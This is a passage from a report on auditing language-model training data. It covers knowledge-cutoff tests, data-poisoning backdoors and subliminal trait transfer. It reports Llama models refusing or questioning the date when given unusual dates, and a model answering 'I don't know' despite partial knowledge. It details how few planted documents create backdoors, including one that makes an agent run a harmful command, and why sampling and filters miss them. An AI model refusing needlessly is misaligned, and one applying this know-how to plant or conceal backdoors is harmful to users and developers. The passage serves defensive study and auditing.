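| Capital city | 100 years | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A knowledge cutoff gives the input time but not how old the pages already were at that time. For the tax threshold, including that age lowers the timeliness score from 0.33 to 0.

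Ballou and colleagues leave the choice of shelf life to whoever manages the data, in consultation with its users. Yesterday's closing price is fine for a long-term investor but useless for someone who trades by the minute. A general-purpose model has both kinds of user, so it has no single timeliness score. The exponent s is also a matter of judgement. Setting it to 2 lowers the table's score of 0.33 to 0.11, and setting it to 0.5 raises the score to 0.58.

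*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for medical AI, includes a later alternative by Heinrich and colleagues. It estimates the chance that a value is still valid as e^(−decline rate × age). With a decline rate of 0.1 a month, a value scores 0.45 after 8 months and 0.04 after 32. The formula suits facts that could change in any month, like someone's address, better than a tax threshold that changes every April.

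### Testing the date against the model

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test for knowledge cutoffs. It distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the source version that the model fits best. A model can have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for news.

Their method for Wikipedia was:

1. Take 5,000 of the most-edited articles and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
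2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It equals e^(−score), where the score is the average log-probability used in membership inference. Since the articles cover the same topics every month, differences in perplexity between months come mainly from the edits.

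The test worked well on models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes Wikipedia as of March 2020, repeated three times. Their perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama's training data included Wikipedia as of March 2023, but the model best fitted articles from mid-2019, almost four years earlier. Falcon-RW used web pages collected up to February 2023, but its effective cutoff was around January 2020.

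Both collections were open, so Cheng and colleagues could search them for the reason. They found two:

- **Old pages in new crawls.** A Common Crawl edition from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back as far as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023.
- **Failures to remove near-duplicates.** Developers try to delete repeated text, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Falcon-RW's makers excluded Wikipedia's own site, and the articles still got in through copies on other sites.

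Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's developers trained one version on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the 2020 Wikipedia, which moved the model's effective cutoff back towards the dates of the older copies in the web crawl. The deduplicated corpus would still have scored higher on a quality check that counts duplicates.

The explanation is convincing for these models because the counts of old versions match the perplexity curves. But perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, so a model could fit the 2019 article on Liverpool best and still answer a question about 2022. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

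### Newer models

Later tests ask the model questions instead. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, and used a program to find the dates at which a model's answers suddenly got worse. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a fact made public that month. They fitted a line that runs level, slopes down and runs level again, and took the month where the slope ends as the model's knowledge cutoff.

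| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | news |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | May 2024 | news |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | news |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | finance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | finance |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | finance |
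| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | finance |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | finance |

The measured dates for Gemma 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the later of two drops.

On this evidence, the stated dates have improved, and OpenAI's now tend to be too early. The cutoff also clearly predicts behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points between the first and last four months of its test window. On the same questions, the accuracy of four older models, all released before the events covered, fell by about 4 points, so harder questions explain very little of GPT-6 Astra's drop.

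Some of the apparent improvement may come from the method, because Li and colleagues date the end of the decline in accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the month that Anthropic gives, so the model knew less about early 2026 than about early 2025. The measurement can also be rough. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with resampled questions, the boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

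Pęzik and colleagues found that many models' scores drop twice. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. They suggest that the first drop marks the end of an early training stage, after which the developer added newer data more selectively. That is possible, but scores for more than a dozen models from nine companies drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have had the same training schedule. A change in question difficulty, or a data source they all used, seems a better explanation.

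With tests of this kind, it is also hard to tell whether a model lacks the information or is declining to answer. When Li and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra answer "I don't know" to questions about January to September 2026, it did so 96% of the time. When they made it choose one of the four options, it got 54% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An auditor who allowed "I don't know" answers could easily date the model's cutoff too early.

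Asking a model for its cutoff is not reliable either. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states, and Grok-4 gave a date about a year before the one xAI states.

### What old data does to a model

The clearest effect is on recall. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. Its answers were right, or close enough, for 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after.

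They then gave the model each company's earlier accounts and asked it to forecast the earnings. Its forecasts were also worse for the later period, but so were an older model's, and chance could explain the difference between the two. The test therefore provides no evidence that missing recent data made the model worse at forecasting, at least for these companies over a few quarters.

Ranking American shares and funds by expected return gave a different result. Relative to the older model, the correlation between predicted and real rankings fell by an average of 0.33 for four newer models after their cutoffs. The fall in the Chinese market was small enough to be due to chance. The American fall most likely occurred because the models had already learned how prices moved in the earlier months. If so, people who test an investment strategy on past data would mistake the models' recall of prices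 for an ability to predict them.

Old text can also dominate a model's answers after the model has learned about a change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. When a question about an absorbed unit gave no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. An undated question would therefore make most of the models that know about the reform look outdated. *ViAdminShift* suggests that the amount of older text may be responsible, which would fit what Cheng and colleagues found, but nobody checked these models' training data.

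In some cases the stated date itself changes how a model behaves. Llama's standard prompt format puts a line with the cutoff, December 2023, directly above today's date. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), researchers changed today's date, in some cases to a year as early as 1941. For the dates that lowered the Llama models' accuracy on a benchmark by at least 10 percentage points, 11–52% of their answers contained a refusal or questioned the date. Four other models with a similar line in their prompts showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

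### Web search

Most popular chatbots can now search the web, so the cutoff matters much less for questions that are obviously about recent events. In the formula by Ballou and colleagues, the input time of a page that the model fetches during a conversation is the date of that conversation. The page itself may still be old, but the months since training no longer count.

But the model has to search first. Pęzik and colleagues point out that it may not recognise a question as time-sensitive, or may find only part of the answer. In a test without search, they asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older, laxer American limits, although the level was exactly the limit the EU had set in February 2024. This is partly a mistake about geography, since the American limits may be right for an American factory.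 But the answer contained no hint that the rules might have changed.

Someone who types an outdated Vietnamese address isn't asking about the news, so they may not think to request a search, and the model may not run one. When search is available, outdated answers are probably a greater risk for questions that seem timeless than for questions about last week.

An auditor now needs to run the same questions twice, once with search off to test the developer's stated cutoff date and once with search on to see the answers users get.

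### One date for many sources

Users need different cutoff dates, so a form with space for only one can't serve them all. Someone testing a model's forecasts needs the latest date of anything in its training data, because a single later article could give away the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff, and recommends treating the release date as the only firm limit. A taxpayer needs the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable.

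Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for this reason. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but its "reliable knowledge cutoff" is February 2025, the month that Li and colleagues measured. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives only the July date. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both.

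OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, but according to Li and colleagues, it also discloses that some training data dates from as late as 6 August. The EU template asks for the latest date of data collection. For Gemma 4, Google gave the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, which may differ from the latest collection date.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 and warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. It doesn't name the domains, so a user with a tax question can't tell which date applies. The card for an earlier model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, also gives March 2026 but has no such warning in the same passage. Both cards would get full marks for this field on a completeness metric.

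Under this formula, a truthful date can make a corpus seem much more current than it is. Suppose a corpus contains 20 copies of a page about tax thresholds, all collected in June 2026. One was written that month, and the other 19 date from December 2023. In August 2026 the new copy is 2 months old and scores 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, while the rest are 32 months old and score 0. For merged data, Ballou and colleagues suggest a weighted average, which with equal weights is 0.83 / 20 = 0.04. An auditor who had only the developer's date of June 2026 would calculate 0.83.

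Ballou and colleagues also recommend treating parts of a dataset separately if their ages differ a lot. For a training corpus, this would mean a record with a row for each source. Here is what one might look like for an imaginary model:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Collected | Years in which the middle 80% was written | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | 85% | 2019 to June 2026 | 2013 to 2023 | 1 |
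| Wikipedia | 5% | June 2026 | 2026 | 3 |
| Licensed news | 9% | May 2026 | 2005 to 2025 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1% | 2024 to August 2026 | 2024 to 2026 | 2 |

The developer could truthfully state a cutoff of June or August 2026 for this model, even though at least 76% of its training tokens would come from web pages written in 2023 or earlier. If RedPajama had come with a record like this, including a breakdown of its Wikipedia text by year, a reader could have predicted the effective cutoff that Cheng and colleagues had to find by experiment.

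It is hard to find out when a page was written. A crawler records when it collected the page, but many pages have no reliable date of their own. Cheng and colleagues could date copies of Wikipedia articles because Wikipedia keeps every past version, which few websites do. Developers that want a firm limit can train only on text they know is older than a chosen date, but they then have to discard whatever they can't date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes three families of such models in its tests. The shares in the second column would also reveal the mix of sources, which the EU allows providers to keep secret.

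A developer could avoid both problems by publishing the model's accuracy on dated questions, month by month, for each subject and language. The results can differ by months. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy reached its low level in March 2026 on English questions about the American market, and three months later on Chinese questions about the Chinese market. Such figures describe the model instead of its data, and anyone with the questions and access to the same version of the model could check them.

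## A few harmful documents in a very large corpus

A model's effective cutoff depends on what is common in its corpus, but other behaviour can depend on documents so rare that hardly any measurement of the corpus would detect them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted harmful documents to find out how many it takes to give a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

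*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model hardly changes with the size of the training corpus. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, doubling the corpus also doubles the number of documents that an outsider has to get into it, so the largest models would be the safest.

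### About 250 documents at every size

The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models' corpora contained far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

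The backdoor was fairly harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The table gives the results for 250 documents, with the last column taken from the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study.

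| Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Planted share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The planted documents' share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect did not shrink. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. With 100 planted documents, the backdoor failed in models of every size.

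Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formula they fitted to these runs, making the set a hundred times larger adds only about five to the number of planted examples needed, although they warn that other formulas might fit as well.

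A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus. Even a billion pages of clean text would not train the model to respond differently to a phrase that never appears in them.

### Other behaviours need more documents

Gibberish is about the simplest response a model could learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model do something like leak data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

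Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated backdoor, in which a model that operates a computer runs a harmful command. They took models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters through pretraining and all the usual later stages, and counted a prompt as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 planted documents, none of the finished models ran the command. With 2,500, the largest model ran it on 1.4% of prompts. When planted documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, about half a million documents, the figure was 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the kind of trigger.

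The number of documents didn't determine the success rate by itself, either. With 50,000 planted documents and the same kind of trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle-sized one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs, and repeated runs at the 0.1% level varied a lot, so chance may explain much of the difference.

A fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, counting the backdoor as learned if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 planted examples.

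Some models also resist one backdoor and readily learn another. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no clear pattern across models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that made a model misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2–15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, although that model was the easiest to train to drop its refusals.

The number of harmful documents seems to matter much more than their share of the corpus, but the figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour in fairly small models. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, while frontier developers report more than 10 trillion in their EU summaries, at least 38 times as many. The exact number isn't very important for an auditor, because even half a million documents would be only 0.05% of a corpus of a billion.

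Running the model on many varied inputs wouldn't do much to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the largest models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when trained with the planted documents and 58.3% when trained without them.

### What a ratio and a sample can detect

Scoring forms such as the one for EU summaries don't examine the corpus at all. But suppose an auditor could measure the correctness of every document in a corpus of one billion, and the only bad ones were 250 planted documents. The simple ratio would be

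correctness = 1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 99.999975%

Rounded to four decimal places, that is 100%. A second corpus with no planted documents and 10 million pages of wrong opening hours and garbled recipes would score 99%. The second corpus does contain more errors, but the first could probably do more harm. The ratio counts every error equally, and an auditor could give the planted documents more weight only after identifying them.

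Scoring each source separately and taking the minimum works better if the planted documents are all in one source. They would lower the score of a website with 2,000 pages to 87.5%. If they were spread over 250 large websites, they would again have almost no effect on the score.

In practice, inspectors take a random sample. The chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one of the 250 is

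1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)ⁿ

| Documents sampled | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 12 million | 95% |

Reading 12 million documents at one minute each would take about 110 people a full year. If an inspector read a sample of 4,000 and found no harmful documents, they could be 95% confident only that the corpus contained fewer than about 750,000 of them, which is 3,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

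All of this assumes that the inspector recognises a planted document on sight, which is optimistic. The web is full of broken pages, so an inspector would probably mark a planted page of gibberish as junk and move on. If inspectors recognised one planted document in ten, they would need a sample of 120 million documents for the same 95% chance. A false statement in fluent prose would be even harder to spot, because the inspector would have to know that it was false.

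### China's sampling rules

China has rules that work by sampling. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. Companies should assess themselves against it and submit a report when they register a public generative AI service. A national standard with similar tests, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

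| Check | What the provider or assessor examines | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | a random sample, in the 2025 text | reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Manual check | at least 4,000 randomly chosen items | at least 96% must pass |
| Technical check, with keywords and classifiers | at least 10% of the data | at least 98% must pass |

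The 2024 document specifies drawing the 4,000 items from the whole corpus. The 2025 standard specifies 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, though it lists the sample sizes and pass rates in an appendix of reference methods.

Both documents list 31 risks. "Illegal and unhealthy" content mainly means the first 29, which include incitement to subvert state power, pornography, discrimination, and breaches of copyright or privacy. The other two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical ones.

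The manual check is good at detecting this kind of content when it is common. If 5% of a corpus breaks the rules, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 200 bad items, and the corpus will fail about 99.8% of the time. If 3% breaks them, the corpus will almost always pass. A regulator concerned with what a chatbot typically says about politics or ethnic minorities has good reason to look at common content, since a model learns its typical behavior from the most common content in its training data.

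The same check would almost certainly miss 250 planted documents among a billion. A 10% sample for the technical check would contain about 25 of them, but that check looks for the listed risks, and gibberish doesn't obviously fit any of the first 29. Even if the software flagged all 25, the pass rate would still be 99.999975%, far above the required 98%, which allows 20 million bad documents in every billion.

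Besides sampling, the 2025 standard requires providers to filter all training data for illegal and unhealthy content, regularly inspect their models for backdoors, and deal with any they find. The inspection requirement addresses the right problem, but the standard sets no pass rate for it and doesn't specify a method. An assessor checks whether the provider has a technical plan and has kept records of the inspections, so a provider could comply while using a method that never finds a backdoor.

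### Scanning everything

Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because whoever plants documents has to act first, and the developer can then inspect both the corpus and the model. A computer can also scan every document, so the developer does not have to rely on a sample. Developers already filter their corpora for quality and safety.

The remaining problem is recognizing the harmful documents. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, which combines types such as images and text. On 19 deliberately contaminated collections, it caught an average of 98.4% of the planted items and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, a scan of a billion documents would catch 246 of the 250 planted ones but also flag 54 million clean ones, so only about one in 220,000 flagged documents would be planted.

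Nobody could check all of those documents by hand, but a developer could delete them unread. Developers of web corpora already throw away far more than 5% of what they collect. But the developer would never learn whether anyone had planted harmful documents, so it would have nothing to put in the documentation.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch almost every planted document. That standard seems too strict for the gibberish backdoor. A filter that caught 150 of the 250 planted documents would have prevented it, because 100 documents were not enough to create it. At TraceGuard's average recall, an attacker would have to plant about 15,600 documents for 250 to get through.

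Other filters catch far less. Three of them had average recalls of 47%, 37% and 7% in the same comparison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, using planted fine-tuning examples that read like ordinary ones. Most configurations found none of the planted examples. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are planted.

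Ordinary cleaning doesn't distinguish planted text from other text either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open corpus. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with ordinary ones. They still protect the corpus a little, because they discard most pages. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into the corpus, which they consider feasible.

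Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting would therefore protect a developer much better against the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied than against misinformation.

### Training that comes later

Later training might weaken what a model learned from a few documents in pretraining. The evidence on this conflicts.

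Souly and colleagues gave a model the language-switching backdoor, which makes it switch from English to German after the trigger. They then trained it on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples taught the model the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor wouldn't know which examples to write.

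Graf and colleagues instead used ordinary fine-tuning data, after planting text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The result is encouraging because the larger models retained less of the effect after fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15%, compared with about 40% for a model with 65 million.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite. At the 0.1% level, with the more effective trigger, their largest model ran the harmful command on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 92.0% after the first round of fine-tuning. After two more rounds, the rate was 92.7%. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible because the model had not learned the format of requests until then. In these experiments, larger models were more vulnerable.

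The difference probably comes from the trigger. A preference for one company can affect answers in many ordinary conversations, so ordinary fine-tuning gives the model chances to unlearn it, but the model has no such chance with a response to a phrase that never appears in the fine-tuning data. If this is right, later training offers the least protection against the behaviour that is hardest to find by testing.

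### Recording who could write to each source

Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the provenance of the corpus as part of a model's security. For this purpose, a record of a source needs to include who could have added text to it. A publisher's own archive and an open comment section differ greatly in this respect, even if both appear under the same web address.

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from a recent Common Crawl edition, so a record that lists only websites would often mislead readers about who wrote the text. A record that marked the pages with outside contributions could make the search for planted documents much easier. At the same rate, a corpus of a billion pages would have about 34 million with comments. If all 250 planted documents were among those, an inspector who sampled only pages with comments would need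 about 410,000 of them for a 95% chance of including a planted one, instead of 12 million from the whole corpus. At a minute per page, that is about four years' work for one person, which a large company could easily afford.

This depends on knowing that the planted text came in through comments. Someone who owns a website can write anything on it, and a list of pages with comments would lead an inspector away from such a site. Hu and colleagues recommend attending to provenance but didn't test whether doing so finds planted text. Checking provenance would probably work best alongside a filter, which could be much stricter with 34 million pages than with a billion.

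Some of the records already exist. Wikipedia keeps every edit and the account or IP address that made it, but it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters Graf and colleagues tested. The Chinese standard requires providers to keep records, such as timestamps and sources, for data they collect themselves, but these records don't show who wrote each part of a page.

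The EU's public summaries give an auditor even less information. A provider has to list the top domains it used, but a site that supplied a handful of pages would almost never be among them, so the provider could get full marks for that list without naming any site that contained a planted document.

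## Traits passed on through data that looks clean

Planted documents are hard to find because they are rare, but a dataset can also change a model's behaviour even if a person reading every item would find nothing wrong. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published the journal version in 2026.

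### From a preference for cats to a list of numbers

Researchers call the model that generates the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves cats.
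2. Ask it for something unrelated, such as more random three-digit numbers to follow 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

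Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% after training on the teacher's numbers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose cats 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model favour cats.

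Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through code and written reasoning, and some of their teachers passed on a tendency to give harmful answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this more serious kind of trait in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport, then used them as teachers for fresh copies of the original model. The table shows the share of answers that were fluent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

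| Model | What it trained on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | no further training | 6.7% |
| Teachers | bad advice or critiques | 83.3% |
| Students | teachers' harmless answers to varied questions | 57.6% |
| Students | teachers' answers to maths problems | 25.6% |
| Students | their own answers to varied questions, scored by the teachers | 67.2% |
| Students | reference answers to maths problems, with the teachers' probabilities for each word | 21.8% |

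Another model had removed any visibly bad answers from the teachers' replies to varied questions. It may have missed some subtly bad advice, so the maths results are better evidence of hidden transfer. The last row is a particular problem for anyone who grades data, because the text was the maths dataset's own answer key. Training students to match the teachers' probabilities for that text still made them misaligned about three times as often as the original model.

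### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple case in which a teacher and a student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step will not move the student away from the teacher's goal and will normally move it closer.

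The derivation by Li and colleagues helps to explain why. Let *d* be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let *J* be a table of how much each parameter affects the model's outputs on the unrelated inputs. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have then changed by about *Jd*. A student that reduces its squared distance from those outputs changes its own parameters by η*JᵀJd*, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

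*dᵀ*(η*JᵀJd*) = η‖*Jd*‖²

This can't be negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. It is zero only if the teacher's training had no effect on its answers to the unrelated inputs.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, which all start at 0. A model's cat score is *a*, and its number score is *a* + *b*. Training on cats moves the teacher to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its number score is 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score, which changes both of its parameters equally, and it ends at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. Its cat score has risen to 0.5 without any training on cats.

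If the student's number score is *b* − *a* instead, the student can raise that score to 1 by moving to *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.5, which lowers its cat score. In a real network, each parameter's effect depends on the values of the others, so two networks with different starting values can respond as differently as these two students.

Li and colleagues tested this on a small teacher network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave the teacher some extra outputs unrelated to digits, then trained a student network only to match those outputs on random noise. The student recognised 75% of digits correctly when it started from the same random values as the teacher. When it started from different values, it recognised 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

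The theorem covers only a single small training step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be. Li and colleagues find that over the many steps of real training, part of each step still moves the student in the direction the theorem predicts. They argue that the rest is noise that averages out, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

### Transfer between different models

The theorem does not rule out transfer between models with different starting points, and later work has found such transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal, for those students only.

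| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting values and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but transfer through sampled text is usually much weaker without one. Exceptions include transfer between Pythia models with different starting values and data order, where the largest rise was 61 points.

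The starting point matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train a small model to imitate a large one. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. Some of this transfer is easier to explain than the transfer in the number experiments, because the teacher can give the word "bear" a higher probability even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

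Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model, because it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. That conclusion seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained every parameter of a small model, and Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, cite a finding that transfer occurs at every size of add-on with suitable training settings.

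A more useful result for auditors is that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. Before Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer wolves, it mentioned them in 8.9% of answers. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in at most 13.1% with no system prompt. An auditor who tests a model under a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss most of an acquired trait.

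### What the numbers contain

Training on random numbers from a model told to love cats can pass on that preference, so the numbers must differ in some way from the model's ordinary ones. An experiment by Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental connections inside a particular model, which other models need not share. They added random noise to each model's parameters and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as choosing nine more often because people say cats have nine lives, the noise should have disrupted them and weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer grew stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another.

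The student seems to learn a simple shift in its internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity mostly in one direction, and that training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed the teacher's shift while it was generating numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

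This also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to a model's activity. The shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. A developer could run the same check before using a teacher's data, but only for traits it had thought of.

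In very small models, a bias can pass partly through how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues recorded these rates for a biased teacher, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with one drawn at random at those rates. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. In larger models, earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so their order matters too.

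### Scoring the two sets of numbers

The two datasets in the experiment by Li and colleagues are a good test of the data quality dimensions. The student model trained on one chose cats 2.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the student trained on the other.

Both datasets would get full marks for content. Each is complete, with the required number of answers and no empty fields. Both are consistent, because a filter can remove every answer in the wrong format. Neither contains a false statement, since a random number can't be incorrect. A datasheet could truthfully describe either one as filtered number sequences.

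Reading the data more closely doesn't help much in finding such traits. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues had other language models inspect the data, and the models didn't find the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini had many rounds to propose instructions that might explain a set of numbers. It never named the animal in 20 attempts, and one of its proposals described a strict solver of number puzzles.

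Hu and colleagues did better with a method called SALVE, which uses the model as well as the data:

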